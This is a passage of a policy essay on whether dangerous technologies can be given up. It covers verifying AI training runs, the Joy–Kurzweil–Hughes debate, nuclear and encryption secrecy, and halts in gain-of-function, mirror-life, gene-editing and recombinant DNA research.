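| Field | Can inspectors tell forbidden work from permitted work? | How widely is it used? | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genetics** | Seldom | Very widely in medicine, farming and industry | Hard to distinguish, many uses |
| **Molecular nanotechnology** | Probably not during research | Not yet in use | Hard to distinguish, few uses, for now |
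| **Frontier AI models** | Seldom | Widely, and increasingly by armed forces | Hard to distinguish, many uses |
| **Large AI training runs** | By size, but not by purpose | On computers that also do other work | Between easy and hard to distinguish, many uses |

Genetics is the easiest of the three fields to classify, because Vaynman and Volpe rated biotechnology themselves. The same equipment can grow a germ for a vaccine or for a weapon. Joy worried mainly about new discoveries, which companies most want to keep from competitors and so have the most reason to keep from inspectors. Chemicals are also widely used, yet their makers accept inspectors, and drug factories may become more like chemical plants as their methods age.

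Molecular nanotechnology is harder to classify because it does not exist yet. Early research towards it would probably look like ordinary chemistry or materials science, so it belongs with technologies that are hard to distinguish. It has no users, so inspectors would have less to disclose. A machine that could assemble almost anything would soon have as many uses as 3D printing, and probably more. An agreement might therefore be easiest to reach now, as the treaty on weapons in orbit was in 1967, although negotiators would have little idea what to inspect. A device designed to copy itself in the wild might be an exception, because it has no obvious commercial use and would be easier to recognise.

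Frontier AI models fit Vaynman and Volpe's most pessimistic category well. A company can use the same model to answer customers, write software and assist an army. An inspector who examined the model closely enough to learn what it could do might also learn how to build one. Training such a model is easier to detect, however, because it requires a large cluster of chips with its own power supply and cooling. Most proposals for checking an AI agreement therefore start with the computers.

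### Monitoring large training runs

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examined such a proposal in *Proving the Negative* (August 2026). He imagines that the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, and to let each other monitor these runs. They may still train models as large as they like, so the agreement gives warning of new models without stopping them.

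National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare the records with lists of chips and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, much as in the chemical treaty. Daley also discusses chips that could use cryptography to confirm how they had been used without revealing details of the training.

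This approach avoids the question of purpose, which inspectors can rarely answer for software. Counting chips is a little like counting uranium in a nuclear plant, except that a finished calculation need not leave any trace on the chip that did it. Monitors therefore depend much more than nuclear inspectors do on records made during training.

A threshold based on computing also goes out of date as training methods improve. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, two years after an agreement began, a training run at the threshold could achieve what would have taken eight times as much computing at the start. Models can also gain abilities after training by using more computing to reason longer about an answer. Daley accepts that the amount of training is a temporary warning sign and that the parties would have to keep revising what they monitor.

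His main argument is that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. The same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and secret government work. Records that confirm the size of a training run might also show how often a company experiments, how reliable its chips are or how quickly a country could gather computing power in an emergency. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more violations but also extract more secrets, perhaps years later from stored data, and a government that foresees this will hand over less.

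The other side then has less evidence and more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the inspected government more worried about spying. Daley thinks each reaction strengthens the next. He compares the problem with the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The right number depended on how much doubt each government would accept, so no instrument could determine it. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspection.

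Daley identifies a real danger but does not show how serious it would be. His evidence is historical, and no two countries have yet tried to monitor each other's AI training runs. Better technology could also help an agreement if it let inspectors ask a narrower question. Missile talks became easier in the 1970s when governments could get the information they needed without entering each other's facilities. Cryptographic chips might allow something similar for computing, if both governments trusted whoever designed and made them.

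Daley proposes building monitoring systems that separate the answer about compliance from other information, and letting the inspected country check what the systems collect and keep. He cites recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement when a major power's intelligence services are trying to defeat it.

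A halt would need stricter checking than the agreement Daley describes. Both countries in his example keep developing AI, so a missed violation gives the other side less warning. Under a halt, the honest country would fall behind for as long as the violation went unnoticed. Either agreement would also require quick detection, because monitors cannot prevent a forbidden training run if they discover it after someone has trained and copied the model. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor the later treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks that would be too long for AI, and wants government agencies, developers and chipmakers to begin joint trials before formal negotiations.

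## Can a field of knowledge be given up, or only some of its uses?

A ban can cover an object, a purpose, a method or an area of inquiry. Governments have often given up objects and purposes. Joy wanted people to limit their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which is a limit on inquiry itself and has far fewer precedents.

| What the ban covers | Example | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
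| **An object** | Nuclear explosives, which Argentina and Brazil gave up even for digging canals | Enrich uranium and run reactors |
| **A purpose** | Making any chemical for use as a weapon | Make the same chemical for plastics or medicine |
| **A method** | Editing human embryos that will become children | Treat the same disease in other ways |
| **An area of inquiry** | Finding out which mutations would let a virus spread between people | Study other questions about the virus |

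Bans on objects, methods and questions overlap. If only one method can answer a question, for example, banning that method also prevents anyone from answering the question. But a ban on an object usually hinders civilian researchers little, whereas a ban on inquiry stops them along with everyone else.

The states that renounced weapons gave up particular objects and purposes, but not the fields of knowledge behind them. The United States destroyed its germ weapons and stopped trying to make more, while its universities and drug companies went on studying the same germs. South Africa took apart its six bombs but kept its reactors, its uranium and much of its expertise. Sweden ended its work on weapons and went on to build twelve power reactors. Argentina and Brazil promised to use nuclear technology only for peaceful ends and kept their enrichment plants.

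### Why Joy wanted to limit inquiry

Joy knew he was challenging a very old value, the pursuit of knowledge. He quoted Aristotle on the natural human desire to know, and acknowledged that modern societies prize open access to information. But he argued that if unlimited research might end in extinction, people had to reconsider even these values.

Joy also had a practical reason for acting before any weapon existed. The last step in building the first atomic bomb was large and difficult, but he thought the last step to an organism or machine that copies itself uncontrollably might be small, and might surprise everyone as the cloning of a mammal had. If so, a government that waits until one exists may have no time to ban it.

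Researchers often cannot tell in advance which knowledge will be dangerous. James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, gave the example of Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice but instead created a form of mousepox that killed every mouse it infected. A ban on biological weapons would not have covered their work, because they had no hostile purpose. A ban on inquiry could have prevented the discovery only if it had extended to ordinary pest control.

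Max More's Extropy Institute essay complained that Joy had not said explicitly how knowledge would be restricted. Past rulers who restricted knowledge burned books, forbade people to read dangerous ideas and put science under state control. Joy proposed none of these, and there are milder methods. A government can, for instance, discourage a line of research by refusing to fund it. But that affects only researchers who depend on public money, and Joy was mainly worried about companies.

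### Kurzweil's three levels

Kurzweil thought the important question was how much to relinquish, and he distinguished three levels. People could give up all technology, as Theodore Kaczynski had demanded during his mail-bombing campaign, or whole fields, such as nanotechnology. They could also give up particular dangerous capabilities while continuing the rest of the field, which Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment. He accepted only the last, and kept the scheme in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

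He had two objections to giving up a field. The first was that engineers in many industries are making things smaller for many different reasons, so nanotechnology is not a single project that someone could cancel. The second was that a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

The objection that a ban would drive research underground is weaker than Kurzweil suggested. He expected hidden development to continue "unimpeded", but secrecy seriously hampered past biological weapons programmes. The objection also applies to his own proposal, since people who would defy a ban on nanotechnology would presumably defy a ban on its most dangerous products. As More wrote, less cautious developers would refuse even fine-grained relinquishment.

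Kurzweil's best example of a narrow limit is a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture. A machine built this way has to receive the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server rather than storing them, so whoever runs the server can stop the copying by cutting off the instructions. Eric Drexler suggested a different safeguard, making the machines depend on an ingredient that is rare in nature.

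The broadcast architecture would let engineers keep most of the benefits of nanotechnology. But Kurzweil acknowledged that it is impossible in biology, because living things carry their own instructions. His example therefore doesn't apply to engineered germs, which he and Joy both expected to arrive before self-copying machines.

Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of modern technology and keep only the good, because a field such as medicine depends on progress in many others. He agreed that the benefits and risks were deeply entangled. This is a good argument against giving up a whole field, but it also makes it harder to believe that a narrow ban could remove only the danger.

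Kurzweil and Joy were closer than their debate suggests. Kurzweil wrote that if they disagreed, it was about the "granularity" of relinquishment. In October 2005, as Hughes recounted, they published a joint article in the *New York Times* that condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications. So Kurzweil was willing to restrict knowledge if it was specific enough to serve as a recipe.

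### How short is the last step?

A narrow ban is fragile when permitted work stops just short of the forbidden step. Suppose it takes 24 months to make a dangerous virus, and the first 23 months of work are also useful for a vaccine (the figures are invented). A team that has finished the permitted part can break the ban within a month. Inspectors who visit every three months will arrive too late about two times in three. The ban would have to cover the last three months to guarantee a visit during the forbidden stage, and vaccine researchers would then lose two months of useful work.

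Uranium enrichment shows that a country can give up a technology's military use even when its civilian use is technically close. Enriching natural uranium for a power station takes roughly 70 per cent of the work of enriching it for a weapon, so a country that has enriched uranium for civilian use has already done most of the work. Argentina and Brazil have nevertheless kept to peaceful enrichment for more than thirty years. Inspectors who measure the uranium have a reasonable chance of detecting further enrichment to weapons grade.

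Inspectors have much less to measure in biology. A few genetic changes may separate a germ that a laboratory is allowed to study from one it is forbidden to make. A finished AI model may need no further development before someone can put it to a forbidden use. Fine-grained relinquishment therefore looks most promising for nanotechnology, where engineers could still design the machines around a limit. In genetics, a ban narrow enough to spare useful research may be too narrow to give any warning.

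### Hughes's case for regulation

Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, shared Joy's view of the dangers but thought relinquishment would never happen. He argued from the history of arms control that a complete ban on a dual-use technology had never been politically feasible, because people also wanted its benefits. Scientists and peace activists had called for nuclear weapons to be given up after 1945, but the nuclear powers believed they needed them, and the nuclear power industry kept producing material that could be used in them. The little progress made had come from inspection agencies such as the IAEA.

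This history supports a narrower conclusion than Hughes drew. The governments that banned biological and chemical weapons never tried to prohibit biology or chemistry, so we cannot infer from their treaties what would happen if governments seriously tried to stop part of a science.

Hughes's argument about defence is stronger. The Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their biological weapons programmes after signing the 1972 convention. A complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would have made it harder to develop vaccines and detectors against them. The same research also helps against natural diseases such as bird flu. Hughes thought that renouncing technology might be riskier over several decades than continuing with it.

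But defence does not require every kind of research. Vaccine developers need to work with germs that already exist. Making a more dangerous germ in case an enemy does so first is a separate decision, and the enemy may reasonably mistake it for preparation for an attack. A ban could forbid that work and still allow most vaccine research.

Hughes wanted global regulation instead of relinquishment. International agencies would monitor research in every country, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He expected monitoring to be more invasive than nuclear safeguards, because people can do dangerous biology in very small laboratories. He cited a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church that manufacturers of DNA-making machines program them to refuse dangerous sequences, fit them with electronic locators and sell them only to approved laboratories. Hughes also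 proposed taxing companies to pay for research into safer designs and defences.

Companies would have less reason to oppose this than a ban, since they could keep most of their products. But the history Hughes describes counts against his plan. The United States and Russia both rejected inspections of their nuclear sites "anytime, anywhere", and talks on inspecting biological laboratories failed partly because of worries about trade secrets. Governments that refused those inspections would be unlikely to welcome an agency that could call for military force. Hughes admitted that his proposal might sound as quixotic as giving up the technologies altogether.

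One of his reasons for pessimism has weakened. He thought the idea of a facility was "completely irrelevant" to AI research, so monitors would have to watch the whole internet. Inspectors could now start with the large clusters that train frontier models.

### Nuclear ideas that were secret from birth

The United States has come closest to outlawing an area of inquiry in its law on nuclear secrets. In 1946 Congress created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material to generate power, except what officials chose to release. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Restricted Data's *About the blog* that the definition was deliberately broad and included data the government had not created. A private citizen's idea could therefore be secret from the moment she had it. Goodale (1979) pointed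 out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

Officials soon had to loosen the rule. Early nuclear scientists could not tell what they were allowed to publish, and in 1954 Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission release whole categories of information. Later procedures let researchers work openly on most new ways of enriching uranium until a method looked able to produce useful quantities. In that part of the field, officials now restricted only results close to practical use rather than the whole inquiry.

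The best-known test of the law came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had figured out from unclassified sources how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent his article to the Department of Energy in February and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

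In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb on 9 March and issued an injunction on 26 March. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article was a mistake that could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which could not be reversed.

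Warren found that the article contained important ideas not available to the public. But according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government gave up, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days.

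Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that the lawsuit itself helped to spread the secret. By going to court, officials showed everyone that they thought Morland's account was worth suppressing. No higher court ruled on whether the law was constitutional, so it remains in force. The law works better on people with security clearances, who can lose their jobs or go to prison, than on outsiders with access to a good library. There is no public evidence that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, probably because, as Warren had noted, a description is a small part of what a country needs.

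### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, requires no rare material, so American officials who wanted to stop its spread had to control papers and software. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency, the country's code-breaking service, warned an engineering society that publishing research on encryption might violate arms export law. The agency's director considered asking for new legislation but settled for a voluntary system in which researchers submitted papers for review before publication. The system collapsed after about a decade, as businesses began to use encryption and the field grew.

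During the 1990s the US government concentrated on exports. It classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. They could readily export only weaker versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, which a computer can try one after another. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in about eight days with borrowed computing time. Every extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home would have taken him 2⁸⁸ times as long.

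Under these rules, the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but refused him a licence for a disk containing the same programs. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code in books, took them to Europe and scanned them back into computers. Its author, Philip Zimmermann, was under criminal investigation for about three years but was never charged. In 1996, a federal judge ruled that computer code was a form of speech protected by the Constitution.

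In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export most retail encryption products after a single review. Export controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption, since for years many foreign customers received weaker versions of American software. The controls failed mainly because online commerce needed secure payments, foreign programmers already knew the mathematics, and American companies were losing sales to them. Joy expected the same kind of commercial pressure in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

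### The bird flu papers

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists had warned Warren that genetic engineering might one day raise the same problem, if scientists discovered a means of destruction that nobody should publish but the public needed to discuss. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, came close to such a discovery. They altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know which mutations health officials should look for in wild birds and poultry.

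The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the Bush administration set up in 2004, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only give advice. Hughes had earlier criticised the arrangement for covering only federally funded research, but the American government had helped fund both studies, so the board had about as much influence over them as it was likely to have over any research.

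The journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to send the missing details only to people who needed them. The officials never found a practical one, partly because laboratories in many countries track influenza. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full. At the end of March, after reading revised versions and learning that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than some members had thought, the board changed its mind and voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence for his manuscript, which it granted. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the details stayed out of print for about five or six months.

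As with Morland's article, officials stepped in after the discovery, when they could only limit who learned about it. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and reviewers had read the papers. The kind of limit on inquiry Joy wanted would have had to stop the ferret experiments before they began. Only influenza researchers stopped any experiments during the dispute. They voluntarily suspended this line of work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later.

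## Have scientists ever given up a line of civilian research?

Scientists have halted civilian research several times, but usually for a short time, for a few kinds of experiment, or before anyone knew how to do the work. Joy wanted a more lasting halt. The best-known cases range from research that hardly any company would pay for to a technique that became the basis of an industry, so comparing them gives some idea of whether commerce makes stopping harder.

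### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research makes a virus more harmful or more contagious. Few companies have any reason to do it, and governments pay for most of it, so they can stop most of it by withholding money. Influenza researchers ended a voluntary year-long pause in 2013, and the American government has since intervened twice.

On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them. It acted after safety incidents at federal laboratories, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies*. That July, staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Some scientists had publicly asked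 for a pause, while others thought the work was safe and necessary.

The pause stopped 21 projects, but NIH later let ten of them continue. NIH also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 its officials asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, about planned experiments in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth argued that the pause did not apply, and NIH agreed. In 2021 NIH told Congress that one of the combined viruses had made mice sicker than the original did, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A pause that depends on an experiment's result is hard to apply, because researchers may not know the result beforehand.

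The pause ended after just over three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) tied the decision to a new framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported at the time that some scientists planned to resume their experiments. By 2019 the government had approved further work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had led the ferret experiments.

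President Donald Trump ordered a stricter approach in May 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a June 2025 notice on terminating or suspending projects. The permanent rules followed in July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called them the first explicit prohibition.

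The new policy is much broader than the 2014 pause. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), it can apply to any biological agent. It denies federal money to research that aims to produce, does produce or has a substantial risk of producing certain results, such as making an agent more contagious or resistant to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Borderline projects can still receive money after a review. Violators may lose federal funding for up to five years.

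*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". But the policy relies mainly on control of federal money, which a private company or a foreign government may not need. A working group will consider what to do about privately funded research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers wanted the government to invest in safer facilities instead. Agencies have until mid-November 2026 to implement the policy, so it is too early to know how many projects it will stop.

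### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food it could digest, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

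In December 2024, 38 scientists set out this danger in the journal *Science* and recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support such attempts. Several had worked towards the goal themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had held a grant to explore building a mirror cell and gave up the project after colleagues in other fields explained the risks. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

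The scientists did not want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Some could make useful drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell, so the proposed halt would have very little effect on drug companies for now.

*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes a February 2025 meeting of 300 people from six continents at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Mirror life was one of the subjects, and researchers met again to discuss it in Paris that June and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026 also includes mirror organisms in its funding ban, in a footnote. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), a longstanding critic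 of gain-of-function research, pointed out the footnote in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and welcomed the addition.

Some scientists think the warning is premature. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Others accept that nobody should build a mirror organism but disagree about where research should stop. Ting Zhu's laboratory in China has been working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

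So far nobody is known to have defied the recommendation. This is weak evidence that it will hold, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium and no product requires one. Restraint will be harder if companies come to depend on mirror ribosomes, since they would then have an interest in the steps just before building a mirror bacterium.

### The nanotechnology that nobody built

Molecular nanotechnology attracted a few investors but never had a product. Zyvex, an American company founded in 1997, set out to build Drexler's assembler, a machine that would put objects together molecule by molecule. It ended up selling instruments and materials.

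The Foresight Institute drafted its voluntary guidelines against self-copying machines after a workshop in 1999. Hughes cites calculations that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 2000 on what would happen if such machines escaped. By one estimate, they could consume all living matter in about a week. But Freitas also found that they would probably starve, overheat or spread slowly enough for people to respond.

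According to Hughes, the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnological research until scientists had investigated every safety issue. It was mainly worried about tiny particles in products already on sale, such as sunscreen. Governments did not agree, and in December 2003 the United States authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology. Most of the money went to materials, chemistry and electronics.

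Drexler's programme still faded, and there are three plausible explanations. One is that it was too difficult. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes already build complicated molecules without them. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict from theory what such machines could do, and it recommended experiments.

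The second explanation is that few of those experiments received money, and the third is fear. Drexler suspected that the leaders of the American nanotechnology programme had dismissed his ideas partly to protect their budget from public alarm about gray goo. Smalley gave him some grounds for this suspicion by accusing him of frightening children.

Technical difficulty probably explains most of why no one built an assembler. Fear in Washington might explain why American officials did not pay for one, but not why no other country built one or why Zyvex turned to other products. Lack of money added to the difficulty, since hardly anyone was testing which parts of the idea worked. In 2004 Drexler argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so engineers no longer had much reason to build the machines people feared. The case is therefore weak evidence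 for relinquishment, but it does show that a government can leave a field undeveloped without banning it if the field needs public money and most experts doubt that it will work.

### Editing children's genes

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that the resulting child can pass on. Unlike molecular nanotechnology, it can already be attempted by a well-equipped clinic. The law forbids it in much of the world. In a survey published in 2020, the philosopher Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it.

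He Jiankui defied Chinese guidelines and scientific opinion. In embryos whose fathers carried HIV, he tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Clinics could already protect such children more simply by washing the father's sperm. The editing also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody could be sure it would work. A third child was born from the experiment after the twins.

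In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, finding that he had forged ethics documents and acted for fame and profit. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The punishment may have deterred others. In 2019 the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead.

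In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing. Each country would forbid it for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and could then allow particular uses after public notice and debate. One signatory was Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who had organised the halt in gene splicing 45 years earlier. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, had doubted that the earlier method would work for changes to inherited genes, arguing that such disputes involved economic self-interest and ethical and religious differences that a conference of scientists could not settle.

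No global moratorium followed. In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for one lasting ten years. One of them represents companies, but those companies mostly develop treatments that don't make heritable changes. They would lose little from a moratorium, and a scandal over edited babies could damage them.

In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable gene editing could be safe. A second company, Manhattan Genomics, also planned to use editing to prevent inherited diseases. Both said they would begin with research, and neither had announced a pregnancy by the end of that year. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. At least three dozen countries have no clear prohibition, so a company can look for a permissive one, just as a patient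 can travel for treatment.

Until recently the restraint was easy to keep because few people needed embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and use an unaffected one. Companies that hope to lower the risk of common diseases, or eventually to sell other improvements, would have a far larger market. The restraint has mostly held since 2018, but companies have not yet had customers for embryo editing.

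### Splicing genes

The halt in recombinant DNA research is the one scientists most often cite as a success. Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different sources. In 1971 Berg's laboratory planned to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

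Other scientists soon found easier ways to splice genes. By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, could join pieces of DNA and grow them in bacteria. Worried colleagues wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for help. In a July 1974 letter, he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. They also urged caution about inserting other animal DNA into bacteria but did not ask anyone to defer that work.

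About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes a disorderly meeting. The participants had very little evidence about the risks, and they had deferred the experiments that might have supplied it. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulators, which Fredrickson thought made them more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted fewer restrictions.

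The moratorium lasted seven months. Berg wrote that scientists observed it universally, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the same. Berg was not a neutral witness, but the field was small enough that its members would probably have noticed a published violation.

NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each experiment a level of protection, from P1, where scientists followed ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, where they worked behind airlocks and showered on leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered laws to control the research but passed none. NIH could enforce the guidelines because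 it paid for most of the work, but they did not bind private companies.

In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Yi (2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, before the moratorium ended, naming Cohen and Boyer as its inventors. Stanford's administrators knew that seeking a patent might look bad while their own scientists were advising others to go slow. The university argued that it could use the patent to make companies follow safety rules. John Morrow, a former student of Berg's who had done one of the key experiments, refused to sign away his claim as an inventor and asked how anyone could patent work that the public had mostly paid for.

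Boyer helped found Genentech in April 1976, and several groups began racing to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, a researcher at UCSF used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results into March, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory that year found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

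Genentech found a legal way around the same rules. The guidelines were strictest about natural DNA from animals, which might contain unknown viruses, so the company paid chemists to build an artificial gene. Its scientists used one to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar a different group might have won the race. Scheffler (2025) found that local rules around Boston similarly enabled the biotechnology industry to operate.

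NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978, as scientists found the dangers smaller than they had feared. By 2004, Berg wrote, researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If the risks had turned out to be real, scientists would have had to give up much more than they did in the moratorium, which covered two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months. Nobody knows whether they would have.

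### Is it easier to stop early?

| Field | Could anyone do the work when the call came? | Products or investors at that time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous pathogen research** | Yes | Hardly any | A funding pause of three years, then a broader funding ban |
| **Mirror life** | No | None for whole organisms | Restraint since 2024, so far untested |
| **Molecular nanotechnology** | No | A few investors | No agreed halt, but little progress |
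| **Heritable genome editing** | Yes | Hardly any in 2018, start-ups by 2025 | One known violation, and growing commercial interest |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Yes | No products, but Stanford applied for a patent four months later | A brief halt, then rules and an industry |

The cases give some support to the idea that scientists stop more easily before there are products, investors and rivals. Recombinant DNA is the best evidence, because the same small community observed a moratorium in 1974 and was breaking or avoiding the rules three years later, when a valuable drug was at stake. But the rules had also changed, and scientists can wait a few months for a conference more easily than they can follow complicated guidelines for years.

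Five cases are also very few, and they are not independent. Berg led one halt and signed a call for another, and later scientists deliberately copied Asilomar. These are also the cases that became famous. Scientists may have quietly dropped other dangerous projects, and other calls for a halt may have failed without attracting much notice.

It is also hard to separate the effects of commerce and difficulty. Nobody could make a mirror bacterium or an assembler, so scientists did not have to resist the temptation to do so. Where scientists could do the work, they often wanted to continue even without a commercial motive. Virologists opposed limits on gain-of-function research because they believed in its benefits and depended on grants for it. Rivalry can also be purely academic. Fredrickson recounts that in 1971 a young virologist would share potentially hazardous viruses only with laboratories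 that agreed to take precautions, and Watson threatened to force him to hand them over.

If starting early does help, Joy's call in 2000 came late for much of genetics, because farmers were already growing engineered crops and companies were selling drugs made by gene splicing. Calls to stop may have the best chance in the short period after scientists can see how a technology might cause harm and before anyone has built a business on it.

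## Have companies ever given up a profitable technology?

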